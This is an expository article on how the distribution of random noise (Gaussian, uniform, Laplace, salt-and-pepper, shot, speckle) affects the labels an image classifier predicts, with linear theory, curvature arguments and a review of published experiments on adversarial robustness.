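# How the choice of random noise affects classifier labels in adversarial robustness tests

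## Random noise, predicted labels and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a label such as "frog" or "ship". One common way to test it is to add random noise to the image, changing the pixel values by random amounts, and check whether the label changes. Such tests belong to the study of adversarial robustness, which concerns how classifiers behave when somebody alters an image on purpose to mislead them. Several defences against such alterations also add random noise.

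The label a classifier gives a noisy image can depend on the kind of noise. For example, a classifier might still correctly label a small photograph of a frog after fine grain is added to the whole picture, but label it "cat" when one pixel in ten is turned black or white. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) tested a vision transformer (a neural network that reads a picture as a grid of patches) on 200 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 96% of the clean images (those not altered to mislead the classifier), 91.5% of the images with the grain and 62% of those with the specks. At least 59 photographs were therefore labelled correctly with the grain but wrongly with the specks. Since the network had mislabelled only eight of the clean photographs, at least 51 of these were also labelled correctly when clean.

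The comparison is uneven because the two kinds of noise differ in size. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the grain had a root-mean-square size of 0.1 per pixel, while black and white specks on a tenth of the pixels have a size of 0.16 to 0.22, depending on the picture. Some of the damage may come from size alone. It is unclear whether the noise distribution, the probability law behind the random changes, still matters when the sizes are equal, and if so, why. One proposed explanation is that some noise disturbs the parts of the picture the classifier relies on. Researchers check this with attribution maps, which score each part of a picture for its contribution to the prediction.

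### How pixels become a label

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The last layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many programs also convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(z) for each score z by the sum of exp(z) over all classes and does not change their ranking.

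The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. Suppose the scores are 6.0 for frog, 4.5 for cat and 1.0 for ship. The label is "frog", with a softmax probability of 81%, and the margin is 1.5. Noise that lowers the frog score by 0.5 and raises the cat score by 0.4 cuts the margin to 0.6, and the label stays the same. If the noise instead lowers the frog score by 0.9 and raises the cat score by 0.8, cat leads by 0.2 and the label changes to "cat". This is a label flip, which is a change in the predicted label when noise is added, whether or not the first label was correct.

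A flip thus depends on the size of the margin and on how far the noise moves the scores. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved that noise can flip a label only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of score changes. This is because the fall in the leading score and the rise in a rival score must together at least equal the margin, and two entries of a vector cannot add up to more than √2 times its length. Noise can also shrink the margin without causing a flip. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that the margins of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, shrank steadily as noise grew, even for images whose answer never changed.

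The flip rate is the share of noise draws that change a classifier's label for an image. To measure it, a tester adds noise to an image many times, counts how often the label differs from the clean image's label, and usually averages over many images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define this quantity for noise but call it "Flip Probability". Their "Flip Rate" is the Flip Probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, so readers cannot compare it directly with a flip rate from another study.

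The flip rate counts every label that noise changes, including changes that don't lower accuracy. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, noise might turn eight correct labels into wrong ones, three wrong labels into correct ones, and two wrong labels into other wrong labels. The flip rate is then 13%, but accuracy falls by only five points. The drop in accuracy can never exceed the flip rate, so the 34-point drop under black and white specks means that at least 34% of the labels changed. A low flip rate doesn't show that the labels are correct. Kalita and Singh found that many wrong predictions of models trained on retinal images were stable under small changes to the input.

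### Six noise distributions

In the table, x is the clean value of a pixel (or of one of its colour channels) and y is the noisy value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the root-mean-square change at a pixel of value x, before any correction for values that fall outside this range.

| Noise | Formula | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | y = x + n, n normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σ |
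| Uniform | y = x + n, n anywhere between −a and a with equal probability | a/√3 |
| Laplace | y = x + n, n with density exp(−\|n\|/b)/(2b) | b√2 |
| Salt-and-pepper | y = 0 with probability p/2, y = 1 with probability p/2, otherwise y = x | √(p(x² + (1−x)²)/2) |
| Shot (Poisson) | y = k/c, k a Poisson count with mean cx | √(x/c) |
| Speckle | y = x(1 + n), n with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σx |

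Gaussian noise looks like the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. It is the standard model of thermal and readout noise in a sensor, according to *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026), an image-restoration paper whose appendix lists these distributions. Uniform noise gives a more even grain with no outliers and approximates the error from rounding brightness to a fixed set of levels. Laplace noise leaves most pixels closer to their true value than Gaussian noise of equal size, but moves a few much further away.

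Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged and turns the rest black or white, as dead sensor elements or transmission errors do. The proportions of white pixels (salt) and black pixels (pepper) can differ. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) defines the noise with a separate probability for each, though its experiments set them equal. Pepper alone barely changes a dark image. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a colour version called impulse noise, which produces brightly coloured specks.

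Shot noise and speckle depend on the picture. Shot noise comes from counting photons. Its parameter c is the average count at full brightness, and a lower c gives a noisier picture. The variance of shot noise grows in proportion to brightness, so bright areas are grainier than dark ones. Speckle, which occurs in ultrasound and radar images, multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to brightness and black areas have no noise.

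Heavy-tailed noise makes large changes to single pixels more often than Gaussian noise of equal variance. In a mid-grey picture with a root-mean-square change of 0.1, Gaussian noise moves about 3 pixels in 1,000 by more than 0.3, Laplace noise moves about 14, and uniform noise moves none, since its largest possible change is 0.17. Salt-and-pepper noise of the same size overwrites 40 pixels in 1,000 and moves each of them by 0.5. Excess kurtosis, a statistic based on the fourth power of the changes, measures how heavy the tails are. It is −1.2 for uniform noise, 0 for Gaussian, 3 for Laplace and 22 for this salt-and-pepper noise.

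All six formulas treat pixels independently, but noise can also have a spatial pattern. Blurring Gaussian noise and then rescaling it to restore the original spread of values at each pixel gives soft blotches instead of grain. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tests this kind of noise, using Gaussian noise filtered to keep only coarse patterns, only fine ones, or all of them. Flip rates were about 50% in every case.

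### Strength, norms and clipping

Noise strength is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the square root of the mean squared change. Papers on adversarial robustness more often use norms, which measure the change to the picture as a whole. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it equals the strength times √d, where d is the number of values in the picture. At a strength of 0.1, the noise has an L2 norm of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 39 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for larger networks.

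The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. At a strength of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, this norm is at most 0.17 for uniform noise, usually between 0.3 and 0.4 for Gaussian noise, and at least 0.5 for salt-and-pepper noise. Two noises with equal L2 norms can therefore differ threefold or more in L-infinity norm, so a test that matches noises on one norm may not match them on the other.

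*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also uses norms to define noise, picking at random from all changes whose norm stays below a limit. The L-infinity norm gives uniform noise, while the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, gives sparser noise, which the paper uses as a model of salt-and-pepper noise. In a picture with thousands of values, though, the L1 changes to individual values very nearly follow a Laplace distribution, which is much milder than real black and white specks.

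Noise often pushes pixel values below 0 or above 1. Most programs then clip the values, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping changes the noise by different amounts in different pictures. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2, it affects about 1% of draws at a mid-grey pixel. At a black pixel it removes every downward change, so the average brightness rises from 0 to 0.08 and the strength of the noise falls from 0.2 to 0.14. A dark or very bright picture therefore receives weaker noise than σ suggests, and the noise no longer averages to zero. The effect also depends on the distribution. At mid-grey and equal strength, clipping cuts about 3% of Laplace changes and no uniform ones, and it leaves salt-and-pepper noise unchanged because its values are already 0 or 1. For a fair comparison, strength has to be measured after clipping. Saving the picture with 256 brightness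 levels adds a rounding error, but its strength is only about 0.001.

### Adversarial perturbations and the uses of noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make the classifier err. Franceschi and colleagues define it as the smallest change that alters the label, so its norm is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the label switches. Attack programs more often fix a maximum size, the budget ε, and search within it. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the classifier's error responds to each pixel value and moves every value up or down by ε, whichever increases the error. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind from a random starting point. A typical budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031, in the L-infinity norm. A change of that size to every value is less than a third as strong as the grain in the frog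 example.

The tester draws random noise without using the classifier, and most of it changes the scores very little, so noise usually has to be far larger than an adversarial perturbation to flip the same label. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. A noise test estimates how often the label stays the same under changes drawn from a given distribution, while an attack searches for one change within the perturbation budget that flips it.

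Researchers use noise as a comparison for attacks, as a test of whether the prediction for a single input is stable, and as a defence. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes the comparison in plots that show a clean image, the nearest error found by projected gradient descent, and errors found with Gaussian or pepper noise. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) tests stability by adding Gaussian noise to an incoming image and measuring how far the scores and the attribution map move. It rejects the image if the movement falls outside thresholds learned from benign images. The best-known defence is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label, with a provable guarantee.

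### How attribution maps work

The region a classifier relies on is the part of an image that changes the prediction most when disturbed. An attribution map estimates this region, though not always reliably. Three families of attribution map are common.

Gradient-based maps start from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to that pixel would alter the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a weakness of this measure called saturation, where a feature that matters a great deal overall can still have a derivative near zero. Suppose a class score rises with the brightness of one pixel, reaches 1 when the pixel is at 0.5, and stays there. At full brightness the derivative is zero, although the pixel produced the entire score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving in small steps along a straight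 line from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image. It averages each pixel's derivative over the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. In the example, the pixel receives its full score of 1. In general, the values add up to the class score of the image minus that of the baseline, a property called completeness. Because of the multiplication, black pixels always score zero when the baseline is black, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. SmoothGrad itself averages the gradient maps of several dozen noisy copies of the image, which makes the map less speckled.

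Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and produces stacks of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell in the last stack. It weights each feature map by the average derivative over that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the grid for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so Grad-CAM can highlight a frog's head but not the outline of its eye.

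Occlusion maps need no derivatives. The program covers one patch of the picture, usually with a grey square, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score falls. It repeats this for every position of the square. Of the three families, this one comes closest to the definition of the relied-on region, because it changes the picture and measures the effect. It is also slow, since moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 16 pixels across a 224-pixel picture takes 169 runs. The map depends on the square's size and colour, and a grey square can lower the score partly because the training pictures contained none. Covering one patch at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. If either eye is enough for the label "frog", hiding one changes the score little, and the map gives both eyes low values.

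## What theory predicts about noise and label changes

The effect of noise on a label is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values plus a constant. The linear result is also a first estimate for neural networks, because their scores often change almost linearly close to a given image.

### The linear case

With two classes, the margin at an image is m = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The label flips when the margin falls below zero. If noise changes pixel i by nᵢ, the margin changes by Σwᵢnᵢ.

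If the pixel changes are independent and average to zero, the change in the margin also averages to zero, and its variance is Σwᵢ²σᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of pixel i and σᵢ² is the noise variance there. Noise on a pixel with zero weight has no effect on the margin, however strong it is. Shot noise, whose variance grows with brightness, affects the margin mostly through the weights of the bright pixels.

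If every pixel has the same noise strength σ, the change in the margin has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. Under Gaussian noise the change is also Gaussian, so the probability of a flip is exactly Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since m/‖w‖ is the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, the flip rate depends only on the ratio of that distance to σ. The rate is 16% when the distance equals σ, 2.3% when it is 2σ, and 0.13% when it is 3σ.

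With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the original class. Adding up the flip probabilities for all rivals counts some draws twice, because noise can lift two rivals above the original class at once. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) derives an exact formula that avoids this. The formula uses a multivariate normal distribution with one dimension per rival, and the correlation between two rivals is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The alternative is to estimate the probability by drawing noise and counting flips. For small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the estimate took about 10,000 draws per image to stabilize.

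### When the shape of the distribution matters

For noise that is not Gaussian, the flip rate depends on how many pixels the weight is spread across. The table gives flip rates for 10,000 pixels with unbounded brightness, a weight vector of length 1 and noise of variance 1 at each pixel. The impulse noise changes a pixel by +10 or −10, with a probability of 1/200 each, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. An exact tie counts as no flip.

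| Noise | 10,000 equal weights of 0.01, margin 4 | Four weights of 0.5, margin 4 | Four weights of 0.5, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 in 100,000 | never | 17% |
| Gaussian | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 16% |
| Laplace | 3 in 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 15% |
| Impulse | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 | 2% |

With equal weights, impulse noise hits about 100 pixels, and each hit moves the margin by only 0.1. Flipping the label requires over 40 more harmful hits than helpful ones. The total change in the margin is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian, and the noise affects the chance of a flip only through the variance of that sum.

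When the weight is on only four pixels, the noise averages out little. Uniform noise of variance 1 changes each pixel by at most 1.73 and lowers the margin by at most 3.46 across the four, so it cannot change the label when the margin is 4. A single harmful impulse can, because it lowers the margin by 5, and the chance of one among the four pixels is about 2%.

Heavy tails raise the flip rate of images with large margins but lower it for images with small ones. At a margin of 1, for example, impulse noise causes far fewer flips than the other three, because it misses all four pixels in 96% of draws.

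The excess kurtosis of the change in the margin measures how far that change is from Gaussian. It equals the excess kurtosis of the pixel noise divided by an effective number of pixels, (Σwᵢ²)²/Σwᵢ⁴, which is 10,000 for the equal weights and 4 for the concentrated ones. The impulse noise has an excess kurtosis of 97, which falls to 0.01 with the equal weights but only to 24 with the concentrated ones.

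Han and colleagues proved that in the limit of many pixels, their formula holds for any independent noise that meets Lyapunov's condition, which limits how much the higher moments of the individual terms can contribute to the total. They describe this as requiring "well-behaved" noise. However, the condition applies to each pixel's noise multiplied by its weight, so it can fail for ordinary noise if a few pixels have most of the total weight.

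Similar results exist for functions that are not weighted sums. *A generalization of the Lindeberg principle* (Chatterjee, 2006) extends a classical proof of the central limit theorem to arbitrary smooth functions. The proof swaps the noise one pixel at a time, for example from uniform to Gaussian, and expands the function to third order at each swap. If the two noises have the same mean and variance, the first- and second-order terms cancel on average. The remaining difference depends on the third derivatives of the function and the third moments of the noise, and *Applications of Lindeberg Principle in Communications and Statistical Learning* (2010) gives the limits both must satisfy. For polynomials, *Noise stability of functions with low influences* bounds the difference using the polynomial's degree and the largest influence of any input. An input's influence is the sum of the squared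 coefficients of the terms containing it. In the example above, the largest influence is 1/10,000 with equal weights and 1/4 with four pixels.

General bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful when flips are rare. The Berry–Esseen theorem, the standard error bound for the central limit theorem, guarantees only that the flip rate under impulse noise with equal weights is within about five percentage points of the Gaussian rate. The agreement at a flip rate of 3 in 100,000 comes from calculating this case directly.

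### The square root of the dimension

Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the label, because only a small part of the noise points towards the decision boundary, while an attacker can move the image straight towards it. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values, its L2 norm is about σ√d, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ. Noise that often flips the label must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388.

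Franceschi and colleagues proved versions of this result for several noise distributions. Let r* be the Lp norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and let r be the radius at which noise drawn uniformly from an Lp ball flips the label with probability ε. For a linear classifier and small enough ε, the ratio r/r* lies between two constants times

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

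The constants depend on ε but not on the image or the classifier. If the weight vector points in a random direction, the expression grows as √d for every p above 1, and as √(2d ln d) for p = 1. It can also be much smaller, and equals 1 when p = ∞ and the classifier uses a single pixel. In that case, random noise needs to be only about as large as an adversarial perturbation to change the label.

Most of the dependence on p in the theorem's noise requirement comes from the choice of norm. The distance r* equals m/‖w‖_q, so the q-norm cancels and r is about d^(1/p) · m/‖w‖₂. The factor d^(1/p) converts the size of a typical pixel change into an Lp radius. For every p, the required noise strength per pixel is therefore the L2 distance to the boundary, up to a constant. This agrees with the linear formula.

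For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that the variances add up to 1, the ratio of the noise magnitude that changes the label with probability ε to the smallest L2 perturbation that changes it is on the order of ‖w‖₂/‖√Σw‖₂. This expression is exactly √d when the noise is independent with equal variance. At ε = 1.5%, the theorem bounds the ratio between 0.35 and 1.13 times the expression, and the exact factor for a linear classifier is 0.46.

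To extend these results to neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the decision boundary is locally approximately flat. Around the image, the boundary must lie between two planes parallel to its tangent plane at the point nearest the image. The planes may be offset from that point by a fraction γ of its distance to the image. The bounds then hold with the gradient at that point in place of w, widened by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. This assumption is stronger than "locally" suggests, because it must hold out to the length of the noise, which can be hundreds of times the distance to the boundary.

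In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had made the same argument with a condition on curvature. They proved that when an attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. An attacker with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long. They tested this on four networks, including VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. With m between d/4 and d/100, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

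These tests did not cover purely random noise, which corresponds to m = 1. The curvature condition is extremely strict in that case. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be over 750,000 times the boundary's distance from the image. The boundary sections that Fawzi and colleagues plotted met the condition only for m of about d/1000. The prediction can still hold when the condition is not met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the evidence for purely random noise has to come from direct tests.

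### Tests on VGG-19

Franceschi and colleagues first measured r for a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, at a flip probability of 1.5%, and fitted one constant to the results. They then estimated r* for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs with an attack program, and used the same constant to predict r. The predictions were close to the measured values for every p they tried.

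The prediction assumes that the weights point in a random direction, so the agreement suggests that VGG-19 spreads its local weights over many pixels. If the network depended on a handful of pixels, uniform noise would have flipped its labels at a far smaller radius than predicted. The test provides less evidence about the shape of the noise distribution, because noise from Lp balls doesn't include anything like black and white specks. The tails also have little effect at a flip rate as high as 1.5%. Even for the classifier with four weights and a margin of 4, the noise strength needed to reach that rate is 1.76 for Laplace noise, 1.84 for Gaussian and 1.88 for uniform.

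The theory also applies to rounding brightness to a few levels, which resembles adding uniform noise. The same researchers compared the predicted number of levels with the smallest number at which VGG-19 kept its label, using 8,000 ImageNet photographs. The prediction was a good approximation. Most photographs could be reduced to as few as eight levels per value without changing the label, although the damage was obvious to the eye.

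The last test confined Gaussian noise to bright pixels. The noise variance was proportional to brightness above a threshold and zero below it, and the total variance was the same for every photograph. If the weights are unrelated to brightness, the location of the noise makes no difference, and r/r* should lie between √d/2 and 2√d. Most of the 30,000 photographs roughly fitted this range, but some with many white pixels exceeded the upper limit, which means they tolerated more noise than predicted.

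The linear formula suggests that the noise fell on pixels with less than their share of the weight. If the noise falls evenly on k pixels that hold a share s of the total squared weight, the ratio is about √(k/s), which equals √d only if those pixels hold their proportional share, k/d. A ratio above 2√d means that they hold less than about a quarter of that share. Franceschi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that white pixels are often background and so not randomly related to the decision boundary. This supports the idea that noise does less harm outside the region the classifier relies on. But they did not measure the weights on the white pixels, so the explanation remains an inference.

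### From error rates to the nearest error

The linear formula can also be inverted to find the distance to the nearest error. If an image's error rate under Gaussian noise of strength σ is μ, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives a CIFAR-10 example in which a linear classifier is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The nearest error must then be 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, over 20 times as far. We should therefore expect adversarial perturbations of the usual size when the boundary is flat and the classifier has a small error rate in noise.

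The same paper reports tests of the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error found by projected gradient descent. For most images, the results were close to the linear prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, with the nearest errors further from the images than predicted.

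Individual images can deviate a good deal from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, noise of σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance calculated for the poodle.

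A related theorem holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is μ, below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Equality holds when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary, so no other shape gives a larger median distance to an error at the same error rate. The five networks in the paper came close to this bound. The theorem does not guarantee an error near the clean image, because it only bounds distances from the noisy copies. Randomized smoothing, the voting defence, uses the same inverse normal function to calculate the size of change its guarantee covers.

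### Stable under noise but open to attack

A classifier can pass a demanding noise test and still be easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how unlikely random noise is to find an error near a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance s and the noise comes uniformly from an L2 ball of radius ks, with k at least 1, the flip probability is at most

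½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2).

For a linear classifier and a CIFAR-10 picture, random noise ten times as long as the smallest successful attack changes the label with a probability of at most about one in ten million. At five times the length, the probability is at most about 3 in 10²⁸. It falls exponentially with d, the number of pixel values, because the noise has a fixed total length, and spreading that length over more pixels leaves less strength for each. If the strength per pixel is fixed instead, the probability does not depend on d.

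In an experiment, Sutton and colleagues also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each test image. The attack succeeded on about 90% of the images, and they tried 2,000 random changes on each of those. At least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error in 2.6% of these images when the changes were up to five times as long as the attack, and in 41% when they were up to ten times as long. For two large ImageNet networks, the figures were 2.5% and 1.4%.

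Random changes are clearly much less effective than attacks, but the 41% figure is far above the flat-boundary limit, which allows at most about 0.02% of images to show an error in 2,000 draws. This may be because the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary, since it searched in only one direction per image. If the true distance were about 0.6 times the length of the attack, one error in 2,000 draws would be common. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

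The contrast between noise and attacks depends on images being some distance from the boundary. The paper shows this with two classes that fill the two halves of a high-dimensional ball. If there is a gap between the halves, the chance that noise of fixed length flips a label falls to zero as the dimension grows, but if the halves touch, the chance stays above a positive constant. This happens because, for most points, the distance to the dividing plane shrinks with the dimension as fast as the effect of the noise does.

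The paper also argues that the choice of noise matters little, because uniform and Gaussian noise both have an almost constant length in high dimensions. But two types of noise with nearly the same length can cause very different numbers of flips, because the direction of the noise relative to the weights also matters. The impulse noise in the example above nearly always has a length close to 100, as Gaussian noise does, yet with four weights and a margin of 4 it causes hundreds of times as many flips.

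### Curvature

A second-order expansion shows what happens when the margin does not change linearly. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, use such an expansion for the score of a class, and it applies equally to the margin:

change in margin ≈ Σgᵢnᵢ + ½ΣΣHᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the margin with respect to pixel i, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to pixels i and j. If the noise is independent across pixels and has mean zero, the first sum averages to zero, and so do the terms of the second where i ≠ j. The average change is therefore ½σ²ΣHᵢᵢ, so noise raises the average margin if ΣHᵢᵢ is positive and lowers it if ΣHᵢᵢ is negative.

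For a CIFAR-10 picture with a margin of 1.5 and a gradient of length 5, the linear formula gives a flip rate of 0.13% under noise of strength 0.1. If the second derivatives add up to −100, or about −0.03 per pixel value, noise lowers the average margin by 0.5. The flip rate then rises to 2.3%, about 17 times the linear estimate, if we ignore the extra spread from the second-order term.

Noise distributions with the same variance shift the classifier's average output by the same amount. Their shape affects the variance of the second-order term, which includes the excess kurtosis times ¼σ⁴ΣHᵢᵢ². Strong curvature along individual pixels therefore makes the classifier sensitive to heavy-tailed noise.

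Dziedzic and Krishnan bound the second-order term by half the squared length of the noise times the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the most curved direction. Random noise rarely comes near this limit. In the example, a largest eigenvalue of 1 gives a bound of 15, but the average effect is 0.005 if all other directions are flat.

Han and colleagues apply their linear formula to networks by replacing the weights with the gradient at the image. For a class of quadratic boundaries, they prove that the error of this estimate grows with the noise strength and with the ratio of the largest curvature to the gradient. *PROVEN* (2018) takes the more cautious approach of bounding the probability that the label stays the same under a stated noise distribution. It calculates the upper and lower bounds from two linear functions that enclose the margin over a region around the image.

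Recent measurements partly support the assumption of flat boundaries. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of boundaries around CIFAR-10 test images. The boundaries curved notably less along random directions than along adversarial ones, and training on adversarial examples made them flatter. Ordinary networks tended to have a more negative average curvature, which means the boundary bends away from the image, so noise flips fewer labels than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance.

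Many networks are piecewise linear, which complicates all calculations based on second derivatives. Their scores have no curvature within each piece and bend only at the boundaries between pieces. For these networks, H has to describe the average curvature over a region about as wide as the noise.

### Where the simple account fails

Some classifiers process each pixel in a strongly non-linear way. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* describes a handwritten-digit classifier, trained on adversarial examples, that appears to have learned to turn every pixel fully black or white. Small changes to the pixels then have no effect, but large ones do. This classifier was more robust to small attacks than an ordinary one but less robust to noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary classifier, and 27.5% under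 20% pepper noise, compared with 81.4%.

The shape of the noise distribution matters for a classifier that applies a threshold to each pixel before adding up the results, and averaging over thousands of pixels doesn't remove its effect. Suppose the classifier treats values above 0.5 as white. At a strength of 0.3, Gaussian noise pushes a black pixel over the threshold in 4.8% of draws, and uniform noise in 1.9%. If all 784 pixels of a digit image were black, about 37 would turn white under Gaussian noise and 15 under uniform noise.

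Real salt-and-pepper noise also breaks the assumption that noise averages to zero. If a proportion p of the pixels turns black or white with equal probability, the average noisy image is the clean image moved a fraction p of the way towards uniform grey. In a linear classifier, the average margin moves the same fraction of the way towards its value for a uniform grey image. Additive Gaussian noise of equal strength shifts neither average before clipping.

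Clipping has a similar effect on the other distributions. On a black picture, at a strength of 0.14 measured after clipping, the average brightness rises by 0.087 under uniform noise, 0.080 under Gaussian, 0.071 under Laplace and 0.020 under salt-and-pepper noise. These shifts can move the classifier's margin more than the random variation around them does. With 10,000 black pixels, each weighted 0.01, the average brightening from Gaussian noise moves the margin by 8, while the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.12. If the weights have mixed signs, most of the shift cancels.

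When noise is correlated across pixels, the variance of the change in the margin becomes ΣΣwᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of the noise at pixels i and j. The correlation is strongest when the same random amount is added to every pixel. For a classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01, a margin of 4 and a noise variance of 1 per pixel, switching from independent to identical noise raises the standard deviation of the change in the margin from 1 to 100, and the flip rate from 3 in 100,000 to 48%. If half of the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01, identical noise cancels out and the label never flips. Blurred noise lies between independent and identical noise. It has the largest effect on classifiers whose weights keep the same sign over areas as wide as the blotches in the noise. If the original noise was heavy-tailed, the change in the margin may also be further from a Gaussian, because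 blurred noise contains fewer independent changes.

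## Experiments that add different kinds of noise to clean images

If a network spreads its weight over thousands of pixels and responds almost linearly, noises of equal strength should flip about equally many labels, whatever their distribution. Testing this on a real network requires adding noises with different distributions but equal strength to the same images. Most experiments instead use the customary settings for each noise, which mixes the effects of distribution and strength.

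### Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise at equal variance

Tabacof and Valle (2015) made one of the few comparisons at equal strength in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. To find out whether adversarial images are isolated points or belong to larger regions that the classifier gets wrong, they added random noise to these images and to the clean originals, and counted how often the label stayed the same.

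Tabacof and Valle tested three classifiers. Two read handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. One of these was a linear classifier with an error rate of about 7.5%, and the other was a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.8%. The third classifier was OverFeat, a convolutional network from 2013 trained on ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they made 125 pairs, each with a clean image and an adversarial version of it, using a program that searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The MNIST pairs started from 125 sampled digits. The ImageNet pairs started from 25 photographs, five each of abayas, ambulances, bananas, kit foxes and volcanoes, and the program altered each photograph five times, aiming for a different wrong label each time.

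The Gaussian noise had the same mean and variance as the pixel changes in the pair's adversarial perturbation. For the heavy-tailed noise, the program drew each pixel's change at random from the values in the perturbation. This kept the variance and heavy tails but removed the spatial arrangement. The average excess kurtosis of the perturbations was 6.5 for OverFeat, 7.8 for the linear digit classifier and 17.6 for the convolutional one, compared with 3 for Laplace noise. Each image received 100 draws of each kind of noise.

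The heavy-tailed noise switched more labels than the Gaussian noise on ImageNet, but the two had similar effects on MNIST. Tabacof and Valle plot these results as curves without giving percentages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

Concentrated weights don't obviously explain the OverFeat result. The perturbations for OverFeat had the lightest tails of the three and covered 146,523 pixel values, so the noise had the best chance of averaging out. Even if the effective number of values were only 100, the change in a linear classifier's margin would be close to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.065. To produce that result, OverFeat would have to depend on very few values or respond non-linearly.

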